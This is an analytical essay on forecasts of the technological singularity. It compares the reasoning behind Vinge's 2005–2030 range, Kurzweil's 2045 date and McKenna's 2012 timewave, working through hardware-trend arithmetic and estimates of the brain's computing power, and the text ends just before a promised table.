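# Forecast dates for the technological singularity: Vinge's 2005 to 2030, Kurzweil's 2045 and McKenna's 2012

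## What is the technological singularity, and what did each of the three predict?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually through greater-than-human intelligence, outruns what earlier humans can follow or predict. People who predicted a date for it, or for something close to it, include the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, and Terence McKenna, a writer on psychedelic drugs. Vinge gave a range from 2005 to 2030, Kurzweil gave 2045 and McKenna gave 2012, but they were not dating the same event.

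### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does at zero. Its use for human history goes back at least to *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. His one-sentence account gives no date for the singularity and does not mention thinking machines.

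The British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for the singularity in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

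The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out in *The Singularity* what Good's chain of machines depends on. Intelligence must be comparable across different systems, or "a more intelligent machine" has no clear meaning. Each machine must also do what it is capable of. A nuclear war or a decision to stop the research would break the chain. Chalmers calls such obstacles defeaters, and he claims only that superintelligence will come if none of them occurs.

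By Chalmers's account, Vinge introduced the term in a 1983 opinion article, but his forecast comes from *Technological Singularity*, an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In it, Vinge (1993) used the word for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the runaway he expected to follow. He thought von Neumann had used it to mean normal progress. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote; without it, there would be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He credited Good with the essence of the runaway but faulted him for not pursuing its worst consequence, that a machine that intelligent would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

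Vinge's essay lists four routes to the singularity, including some that don't rely on artificial intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Having several routes makes the event more likely, as Vinge pointed out, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the event has happened. He remarked in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. He plainly did not think that the singularity had already arrived, so "greater than human" must mean more than that, but the essay does not specify how much more. It does distinguish "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. Vinge suggested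 that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might never reach a human insight.

### Three meanings under one word

The term "singularity" came to cover so many ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, sorted them into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

The school of accelerating change holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong form holds that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, from which a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when artificial intelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky named Kurzweil as an advocate.

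Vinge represents the "event horizon" view. Humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for as long as they have existed, and a technology that improves on human intelligence will make the future different in kind. The strong form of the claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter-than-human mind will do requires being as smart as it is, just as predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would require playing at its level.

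The remaining school, the intelligence explosion, is that of Good and Yudkowsky. Its strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and not necessarily along a smooth curve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* later divided this feedback into loops through software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training new models, and the chip production loop has the longest because it requires new factories.

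Yudkowsky mainly argued that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. A forecaster who extends today's hardware trend beyond the arrival of smarter-than-human machines is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable, and is assuming a pace that the intelligence-explosion school expects progress to exceed. This affects Kurzweil's forecast, which puts the singularity about sixteen years after human-level AI (a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks people do). Vinge mostly avoids this problem because he dates only the creation of a superhuman mind.

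In the questions and answers that accompany his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, and notes that physicists draw sound conclusions about black holes without having been inside one. This is a fair defence of making some claims about what follows the singularity, but it gives no reason to think that progress will stay on its earlier curve once machines are doing the research.

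Vinge and Kurzweil do not keep to the schools that Yudkowsky assigned them. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature and observed that Vinge's essay alone uses several. The essay relies on a steady hardware trend, describes an "opaque wall" that science-fiction writers felt across the future, and predicts a runaway. Kurzweil's definition also mixes meanings, combining smooth growth with machines that redesign themselves and progress too fast for unaided people to follow. One of Sandberg's nine meanings is progress that literally becomes infinite, and he found few people, if any, who thought it plausible. Vinge (2005) had already disowned that meaning in a conference talk, where he explained the word as marking a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

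In the same talk, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff" from a "soft takeoff". In a hard takeoff, the whole transition might take less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may still be arguing about when it began and ended. Vinge cited Kurzweil's book as an example of the soft kind. To date a soft takeoff to a single year, an author needs a rule for which moment of the transition counts.

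### The forecasters and their claims

History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* describes Vinge as a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer. His novels had dealt with runaway intelligence before his 1993 essay did. Kurzweil did more than anyone except Vinge to spread the term. Chalmers credits Vinge's essay and Kurzweil's popular book with bringing it into wide use.

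McKenna grew up in a Colorado ranching town, studied ecology and shamanism at Berkeley and travelled through Asia and South America in search of mind-altering plants, according to Scientific American's *Was Psychedelic Guru Terence McKenna Goofing About 2012 Prophecy?* (2012). Drug experiences in Colombia in the early 1970s led him to develop the timewave, a curve built from the I Ching, the ancient Chinese book of divination. The curve is supposed to chart the rise and fall of "novelty" in history. McKenna died in April 2000, more than twelve years before his predicted date in 2012.

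| Author | Event | Date or interval | Year of the claim | Kind of reasoning | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Creation of greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes | 2005 to 2030 | 1993 | Trend in computer hardware | Would be "surprised" by a date outside the interval; allows that it may never happen |
| Kurzweil, precursor | Machine intelligence matches the range and subtlety of human intelligence | By the end of the 2020s | 2005 | Trends in computing and brain scanning | Stated as a plain expectation |
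| Kurzweil, singularity | Technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced humans to follow | 2045 | 2005 | The same trends, carried further | A single year, stated flatly |
| McKenna | The timewave ends in a huge spike of novelty, of unspecified nature | 21 December 2012 | 1975 for the year 2012; the exact day by 1999 | A mathematical pattern fitted to history | "A weak case"; said "No" when asked if he really expected it |

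Kurzweil has two rows because his forecast has two stages. He dates machines that match human intelligence to 2029, but calls them "just the precursor". The singularity itself, which he dates to 2045, comes when machines have redesigned themselves so often that the intelligence created in one year is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Chalmers uses AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far above that person as the person is above a mouse. In these terms, Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is for AI, Vinge's interval is for AI+ (or an enhanced human at the same level), and Kurzweil's 2045 forecast is for AI++ or beyond.

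Much of the gap between 2030 and 2045 therefore comes from different definitions. Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to "soar past" the human level once it has matched it. His schedule suggests that the event Vinge predicted would happen in the early 2030s, close to the end of Vinge's range. Chalmers listed that range alongside Kurzweil's date for human-level machines and left out 2045. A superhuman machine in 2030 would confirm Vinge's forecast without settling whether Kurzweil was right about 2045.

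McKenna's event is less clearly defined, as he acknowledged. "It's a prediction of an unpredictable event," he told his interviewer in 1999. It might be a truly intelligent computer, a time machine, an alien spaceship or an asteroid. In his lectures he also warned of machines smarter than any human. His forecast overlaps with Vinge's only if the event is the intelligent computer, since an asteroid would have fulfilled it but been unrelated to what Vinge and Kurzweil predicted.

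The three also differ in how firmly they held their views. Vinge gave a range and implied that a date outside it was unlikely, though he gave no probability. In 2005 he still called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", but judged it the most likely non-catastrophic future. Kurzweil said that nobody can predict which project or company will succeed, but that the overall course of information technology is predictable, just as a gas behaves predictably even though no one can track its individual molecules. McKenna called his theory "a trillion to one shot" and himself a "visionary fool". Because he also told audiences that something apocalyptic would come on the day, it is hard to say what he believed, and a fair comparison should not assume he was as certain as Kurzweil.

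### Three kinds of growth

Much of the dispute about dates concerns the shape of the growth curve. In exponential growth, the doubling time stays constant. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 2, 4, 8 and 16 in the first four years, and 1,024 after ten. Kurzweil applies this arithmetic to information technology, where yearly doubling would give a factor of about a thousand in ten years, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty.

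In double exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and is squared every year grows to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. It doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. The numbers soon become enormous, but the quantity is still finite at the end of every year.

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Chalmers quotes an example that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work its designers experience, and that the designers are machines running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the ones after it take six months and three months. Speed is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 after 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years. The intervals add up to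 four years, so infinitely many doublings occur before the fourth year ends. These figures fit Sandberg's formula for hyperbolic growth, N = C/(T − t), where N is the growing quantity, t is the time elapsed and T is the date at which N becomes infinite. Here C and T both equal 4.

Sandberg discusses a model in which knowledge X grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. If φ is even slightly above 1, the model becomes infinite at some finite date T. No physical quantity can become infinite, and Chalmers notes that the known laws of physics rule out endless doubling of speed. Sandberg compares the model's infinity to those in theories of gravity, which mark the limits of the theory. On that reading, the formula must have stopped applying by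 T.

A hyperbolic growth curve reaches infinity at a specific date. Exponential and double exponential curves have no such point, so a forecaster who uses one has to choose a level, such as the computing power of a human brain, and work out when the curve will reach it. Vinge and Kurzweil both reason from curves of this sort, so their dates depend on the chosen level as well as the trend. McKenna's timewave has a built-in end point, but someone has to decide how to align the curve with history to give that point a calendar date.

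## How did Vinge arrive at 2005 to 2030?

Vinge extended a trend in computer hardware and judged how soon superhuman intelligence would follow once the hardware was powerful enough. He stated the forecast in a few sentences, without a formula, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the symposium version of his essay. Much of his reasoning can be reconstructed from later passages on the power of the brain and the difficulty of software.

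### From hardware to superhuman intelligence

Three of Vinge's four routes to the singularity depend largely on better hardware, and only the fourth, biological improvement of the brain, seemed independent of it. Hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades, a trend for which Vinge cited *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Based largely on that trend, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years.

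A hardware trend can only show when computers will reach a certain power. To predict when a superhuman mind would arrive, Vinge also needed an estimate of how much computing power such a mind requires. He had to assume that programmers could use that power, and that superhuman machines would soon follow human-equivalent ones.

Vinge addressed the last assumption in a parenthesis, writing that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is "little doubt" that they can construct more intelligent beings shortly afterwards. In a 1995 interview with Wired magazine (held in Elon University's collection of predictions), he called the step "only a small leap". The claim is easy to defend for weak superhumanity, which needs only more speed. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, a program that thinks at human speed will think about a thousand times faster after fifteen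 years, even if nobody has a new idea about how minds work.

Vinge thought that strong superhumanity, meaning a better kind of mind and not just a faster one, was the better guide to what would follow, but faster hardware does not supply it. In 2008 he still thought that a successful experiment might transform the world within hours. Gizmodo quoted him reasoning that malicious computer code can spread quickly and that early humans, when they arose, could change things far faster than other animals. Both analogies concern how quickly a superior system acts once it exists, so they are little help in estimating how long people would need to get from a human-equivalent machine to a superior one.

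### Why he named years

Vinge might have left his forecast at "thirty years" if the writer Charles Platt had not pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" moves forward with the calendar, so anyone can repeat it indefinitely without being wrong. Moravec himself had made an especially optimistic claim in his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He estimated that computers were a million times less powerful than the brain, argued that engineers could close the gap in ten years, and thought human equivalence possible by the next decade.

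Vinge gave the calendar years 2005 and 2030 as his limits to avoid what he called a "relative-time ambiguity". His round figure of thirty years, counted from 1993, gives 2023, which is seven years before the later limit. He also remarked that he would be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty". Twenty years from 1993 is 2013, which might have been his central guess, although the remark is too casual to be strong evidence.

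### How far computers were from the brain

Vinge took his figures for the brain from a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", which the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist outside biology, but disagreed about how much computing a brain does. They expressed the gap in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

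- A minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within three orders of magnitude of the brain.
- Most accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, which means between 2002 and 2032.
- Another minority conjectured that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the gap might be as large as ten orders.

Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand its circuits fairly well and robot vision programs do a similar job. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) wrote that the retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, and that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Matching the retina would therefore take about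 a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so it would need about 100 trillion.

The weakest step is the last one, because Moravec had to assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina does. In *Mind Children*, he had extrapolated from the number of neurons instead of volume and arrived at about 10 trillion operations a second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he explained that switching to volume had raised the requirement, but that computing costs had meanwhile fallen faster than before, so he could still expect a 1,000-dollar machine to match the brain by about 2030.

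Other methods give different estimates of the brain's computing power. In IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report on the singularity, the science journalist John Horgan multiplied a quadrillion synapses, the connections between neurons, by ten signals a second. This gave 10 quadrillion operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's later figure. Kurzweil based his dates on his own estimate.

These disagreements matter less than their size suggests, because computing power that grows exponentially can increase by a large factor in a modest number of years. Vinge gave no doubling time, but eighteen months was a common rule of thumb. A tenfold increase takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings, which is about five years at that rate. Three orders of magnitude therefore take about fifteen years from 1992, and ten take about fifty. The table also shows the dates for a faster and a slower rate.

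| Gap between computers and the brain in 1992 | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000) | 2002 | 2007 | 2012 |
| 10 orders of magnitude (a factor of 10 billion) | 2025 | 2042 | 2058 |

At eighteen months per doubling, the majority's range of ten to forty years corresponds to a gap of two to eight orders of magnitude. Even people who accepted the trend could therefore disagree by a factor of a million about the brain's computing power. The table also includes uncertainty about the trend itself. For its larger gap, doubling every two years instead of every year makes the date 33 years later.

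Vinge may have arrived at 2005 to 2030 by trimming Moravec's range of 2002 to 2032. He cited Moravec's book for the hardware trend and reported Moravec's estimate as the majority view. But he showed no calculation and never said that he had taken his interval from Moravec's, so he may instead have picked round years that felt right.

### The allowance for software

If Vinge did take his interval from the hardware estimates, he left out a delay that he expected. He thought it foolish to hope for human-equivalent intelligence before hardware was as powerful as a brain. He also expected developing the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", so self-aware machines would not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

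If "substantially" means ten times the power of the brain, that delay is about five years, and Moravec's range becomes 2007 to 2037. If it means a hundred times, the range becomes 2012 to 2042. Vinge's interval ends in 2030, two years before the majority's latest date for the hardware alone. His own premises support a later upper limit than the one he gave, at least for the route through artificial intelligence.

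Two of his other routes make the early part of the interval more plausible, because neither has to wait for a computer as powerful as a brain. When a person works closely with a computer, or millions of people work through a network, human brains supply the abilities that programmers do not know how to write. Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification. He considered it much easier than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved", and he suggested that the Internet might bring about the singularity before anything else did.

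On the eighteen-month assumption, the ten-order conjecture gives 2042, well outside the interval. Vinge concluded that if the gap was that large, "we might never see a Singularity", rather than extending his upper limit. Better hardware requires increasingly complicated design work, and he thought engineers would be unable to keep up unless machines did more of it. If machines did not become intelligent enough for the task, hardware progress would stall before it closed the gap.

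This helps explain why Vinge could doubt whether the singularity would happen and still be fairly confident about when. He thought it would probably come within a few decades or never, with little chance of a late arrival in, say, 2060. The argument assumes that hardware progress would stall without intelligent machines to design the hardware. If engineers using ordinary design tools can keep the trend going for fifty years, a late singularity is quite possible and 2030 is too early a limit.

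### The signs of failure

Vinge described what he would expect to see if the singularity was not going to happen. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, leaving the world with very powerful computers that nobody could improve much further, and nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably regard the period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress. He added that the same would follow if the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle, who both argued against thinking machines, were right.

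The levelling-off did not come, at least not in the general form he described. The clock speeds of individual processors did stop rising quickly in the mid-2000s, but the main cause was heat, and manufacturers kept total performance growing by putting several processors on one chip. In a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) noted that the largest computers had reached the petaflop range, a quadrillion arithmetic operations a second, and judged that hardware was still on Moravec's track. Katja Grace (2015), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, compared computing prices with a graph that Moravec had drawn in 1997. The graph implied a price of about one dollar for a billion operations a second, while she estimated about three dollars. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, actual prices were about two and a half years behind the graph, which is close for an extrapolation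 across eighteen years.

A quadrillion operations a second is also ten times Moravec's later estimate for the brain. Instructions and arithmetic operations are not quite the same unit, but on that estimate the largest machines had passed the brain's power by 2010, well inside the majority's range. No superhuman intelligence arrived with them, which is what Vinge's remarks about software would suggest. The hardware trend can show when a necessary condition is met, but it is much less useful for predicting the date after that, because the date then depends on how long the software takes.

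In notes added to the essay in 2003, Vinge wrote that the original had missed the strongest argument against the singularity, which concerned software. Even with enough raw computing power, people might not be able to organize the parts to behave in a superhuman way. He half-jokingly expressed this worry as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Under Vinge's counterpoint, the best possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware.

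Suppose that software effectiveness equals the base-10 logarithm of hardware power. When hardware improves from 1 to 1,000, software improves from 0 to 3, and it takes another thousandfold improvement in hardware to get from 3 to 6. If hardware doubles every eighteen months, its power grows exponentially, but software gains only about 0.2 points a year and never speeds up. Vinge had no measurements to support this rule, but it shows how hardware could keep improving exactly as he had predicted without producing the runaway.

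Vinge later described how software failures could also stop hardware from improving. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), his notes for a talk to the Long Now Foundation, describes an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which companies start ever larger software projects to exploit new hardware, and the projects fail so badly that the companies have to abandon them. Customers stop asking for faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow their development, and Moore's law fails even though no physical barrier is in sight. Research on new materials then stagnates, partly because it needs better computers. Simple, regular components such as data storage keep improving longest. In 1993 Vinge had attributed a possible stall to the difficulty of designing hardware, but here the cause is a lack of demand for it.

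Demand for advanced chips has instead grown, in large part because companies use them to train AI systems. Vinge had named a way around the software problem in 2003, when he proposed tracking progress with large software projects and progress in applying ideas from biology to large parallel computer systems. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told programmers that the hardware might at last be good enough for biological approaches such as neural networks, and that programming might become an exercise in training or teaching. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that developers train on large amounts of data. This is evidence against the particular failure he feared, in which engineers never get past writing ever larger programs by hand, but it does not show that training will produce superhuman intelligence by 2030.

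### What Vinge said later

In his 2003 notes, Vinge still called the time range "reasonable", but he had become more critical of the method behind it. He corrected his account of the four routes, observing that biological improvement of the brain also depends on computer hardware, if only indirectly. Having several routes still protects the forecast if one line of research fails, but a long stall in hardware would hold back all four.

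In the same notes, Vinge wrote that a soft takeoff might last for decades, perhaps more than a century. This makes it hard to give the singularity an exact date, because a transition that long could begin inside his interval and end long after it. His forecast presumably refers to the beginning, since he dated only the creation of a superhuman mind.

By April 2005 Vinge was advising the programmers at USENIX not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated". He recommended developing several credible scenarios and watching for symptoms of each. Three of his four scenarios were futures for Moore's law: a catastrophic collapse, a levelling-off and continued growth. The singularity belonged to the third. This advice would turn the "2005 to 2030" in his own essay from a prediction into the timetable for one scenario, in which the hardware keeps improving and the software keeps up.

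In *Signs of the singularity*, his contribution to the IEEE Spectrum report, Vinge (2008) again warned that outright forecasting from trends risks embarrassment. Yet he repeated that he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030, provided that the world avoided catastrophes large enough to stop it. His 1993 sentence did not include this condition, which means that a nuclear war that ended AI research would not count against his forecast, though slow progress in peacetime still would.

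Other contributors to the special report doubted the date or the whole idea. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, strongly suspected that truly human-like artificial intelligence would not come before 2030. He wanted such a machine to recognize objects like a two-year-old, use language like a four-year-old, handle things like a six-year-old and understand people like an eight-year-old, and he thought this might take ten years or a hundred. Brooks had also suggested that computation may be the wrong way to describe what a brain does. Vinge conceded that this objection could be fatal if researchers were badly wrong about the nature of thought, though he noted that his other routes relied on much more than formal computation. Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder after whom Moore's law is named, did not expect a singularity for a long time, if ever. He thought human development involved much more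 than intellect, such as the use of the hands.

In his 2010 talk, Vinge said that friends had begun to ask him whether the singularity was on schedule. He told them he still considered it the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, on the same timetable. So many projects were advancing at once that what he saw from year to year felt to him more like an avalanche than a trend. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists further talks up to 2013, and none of their titles suggests a new date. He died in March 2024, more than six years before the end of his interval.

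## How did Kurzweil arrive at 2045?

Kurzweil chose 2045 as the year when $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined. Unlike Vinge, he published his numbers, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), so anyone can redo the calculation with other inputs. The curve in his appendix doesn't reach that level until 2049, and computing prices have fallen too slowly since 2005 to meet either date.

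### The calculation

Kurzweil measures computing power in computations per second (cps). For the brain, he collected several estimates, each scaled up from one well-studied region. Moravec's work on the retina gave 10^14 cps for the whole brain. A program that locates sounds as well as people do needed about 10^11 cps, and the brain regions involved contain at least a thousandth of all neurons, which again gave about 10^14. A simulation of part of the cerebellum needed 10^4 cps per neuron, or 10^15 for a brain with 10^11 neurons. Kurzweil used 10^16 to be conservative. He took the agreement between the estimates as evidence that they were about right, but they all depend on the rest of the brain working much like the region studied, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

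AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the rest of the argument. Ten billion people with 10^16 cps each have 10^26 cps in total. In 2005 the world spent more than $100 billion a year on computing, which Kurzweil expected to rise to $1 trillion by 2030. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 cps, so $1 trillion a year would add 10^26 cps of machine computing annually, as much as all living people have. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 cps, and a year's production would be 10^35 cps, a billion times the human total.

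In general, the ratio of new machine computing to human computing in a given year is

R = (B / 1,000) × P / H

where B is yearly spending in dollars, P is the computing power that 1,000 dollars buys, and H is the computing power of all human brains. With B at 10^12, the first factor is 10^9, and R is a billion exactly when P equals H. The "one billion times" in Kurzweil's description of 2045 is therefore just a trillion dollars divided by 1,000 dollars. If he had quoted prices per 100 dollars and waited until that sum bought one humanity of computing, the multiple would have been ten billion and the date a couple of years later.

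### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's forecast requires computing to keep getting cheaper for forty years, at an increasing rate. He expects this because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes it easier to design the next. For example, engineers use this year's computers to design next year's.

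Kurzweil treats Moore's law as one part of a longer trend. He traces the growth of computing power per dollar through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. When transistors can't shrink any further, he expects another technology to take over, probably three-dimensional circuits built from molecules. He accepts that physics sets a limit, but he puts it at around 10^42 calculations per second or more for a kilogram of matter, far more than his date requires. This reasonably answers critics who say that no exponential trend lasts forever, since this one only has to last until the 2040s, but it doesn't show that the next technology will arrive on time.

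He also applies the law to progress in general. According to Kurzweil, the rate at which new technical approaches replace old ones doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This is hard to check because progress in general has no agreed unit. But the 2045 date depends only on the narrower claim about computing power per dollar, which people can measure.

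*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, gives a mathematical version of the argument. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a dollar buys. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, so V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so dW/dt = c₂V. Combining the two gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth.

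He then adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that N also grows exponentially, as c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows at the rate dW/dt = c₂NV, so its percentage growth rate is proportional to N. The solution has an exponential inside another exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

Suppose N doubles every ten years and W at first takes two years to double. Ten years later W doubles in about one year, and ten years after that in about six months. Kurzweil believes he sees this double exponential growth in the historical data, where computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years mid-century and every year by 2005.

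In the same appendix he also derives a double exponential without including spending, by assuming that knowledge benefits from a network effect. Since both mechanisms produce the same kind of curve, a good fit to past prices can't show which is at work, or whether either will continue. He also considers equations that reach infinity at a finite date, but rejects them because matter and energy appear to be finite.

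### The appendix curve reaches the target in 2049

Kurzweil fitted the following curve to the calculators and computers of the twentieth century:

cps per 1,000 dollars = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 1900, the exponent is 6 − 11, or −5, so 1,000 dollars bought one computation every 100,000 seconds, a little over a day. For 2000, the exponent is 20.4 − 11, or 9.4, so 1,000 dollars bought about 2.5 billion computations a second. The fraction 20.40/6.00 equals 3.4, so the yearly growth rate becomes 3.4 times as high over each century, which bends the curve upward. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2045.

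For 2045, 3.4 raised to the power of 1.45 is 5.90. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 24.4, so 1,000 dollars buys about 10^24.4 cps that year, one-fortieth of the 10^26 that Kurzweil needs. The curve passes 10^16 in 2023 and 10^26 in 2049, and the appendix lists both years. Kurzweil never explains why the main text gives 10^26 cps for 1,000 dollars by the mid-2040s.

The figures in the main text are also hard to reconcile. Kurzweil predicts there that 1,000 dollars will buy 10^17 cps in the early 2030s, but both the book and his questions and answers about it predict that the same sum will buy 10^19 cps, the power of a thousand brains, by 2030. Starting from the lower figure, computing power per dollar would have to double every five or six months to reach 10^26 cps by 2045. His own curve rises more slowly, doubling every eight to ten months in that period.

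A four-year discrepancy is small for a forecast made forty years ahead, and 2045 may be a rounded date. Kurzweil argued that the result hardly depends on his estimate of the brain's computing speed, which is true on the appendix curve. One estimate he mentions is a hundred times lower than his 10^16 cps. He also calculated that simulating the details of every neuron might take 10^19 cps, multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 1,000 computations per signal.

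| Computing power of one brain | Year 1,000 dollars buys one brain | Year 1,000 dollars buys all human brains |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 cps | 2017 | 2044 |
| 10^16 cps | 2023 | 2049 |
| 10^19 cps | 2032 | 2055 |

The highest and lowest estimates for the brain differ by a factor of 100,000 but give dates only eleven years apart. The date is much more sensitive to the curve. If the value for 2000 had been ten times lower, with the rest of the formula unchanged, the curve would bend slightly less and reach 10^26 in 2055. That tenfold change delays the date as much as a thousandfold change in the estimate for the brain.

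The model of knowledge and resources gives a reason to expect the curve to bend upward, but the amount of bend comes entirely from the historical fit. In the model, the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to N. In the fitted curve, that growth rate rises by about 1.2 percent a year, so N would have to grow at that pace too. But Kurzweil expected spending on computing to increase tenfold between 2005 and 2030, which is almost 10 percent a year. If N means spending, the model makes computing power per dollar grow ten times as fast in 2030 as in 2005, doubling about every five weeks, which is far faster than Kurzweil forecast.

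### Hardware prices since 2005

In 2005, Kurzweil predicted that computing power of 10^16 calculations per second would cost about $1,000 by 2020. His chart for ordinary processors reached that level only in 2025, but he thought that specialised chips and the idle capacity of computers on the internet would bring the date forward.

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the earlier book came out, after adjusting for inflation. His price graph ends in 2023. The appendix curve rises about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, twenty times the improvement he reports. That improvement amounts to about 13.5 doublings in eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, which is also the rate he gives in the new book.

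If 1,000 dollars bought about 5 × 10^10 cps in 2005, as the curve gives, then by 2023 it bought about 5 × 10^14. That would be enough for a brain at the lowest of the three estimates, but only a twentieth of the 10^16 that Kurzweil used. With a doubling every sixteen months, 1,000 dollars would buy 10^16 cps in about 2029, nine years later than he predicted.

The growth now looks less like a double exponential too. On a graph with a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line and double exponential growth bends upward. Kurzweil's new book describes the trend as "a roughly straight line", and he told the radio programme Science Friday that it was "an absolutely straight line". His figures do bend slightly, with an implied doubling time of about twenty months from 1959 to 2005 and sixteen months since then. To match the appendix curve, the doubling time would have had to average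 twelve months after 2005, and it would have to shorten further in the decades ahead.

Other measurements show slower progress. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, covers 470 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which developers train most AI systems) released between 2006 and 2021. Performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years across all the GPUs, and every 2.07 years for those that machine-learning researchers typically used. Epoch AI later found a doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips sold between early 2023 and the end of 2025.

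Part of the difference from Kurzweil's sixteen months arises because his graph uses the best price available in each period, while Epoch's recent figure is an average weighted by spending, which Nvidia's more expensive chips dominate. The precision of the arithmetic also matters. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which uses Epoch's data, counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now usually train AI systems with shorter numbers, which chips process faster. A series that lets precision fall will show more progress than one that holds it fixed. Neither choice is obviously right for a comparison with the brain, because nobody knows what precision a brain needs.

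The table below starts from 5 × 10^14 cps for 1,000 dollars in 2023 and applies a constant doubling time.

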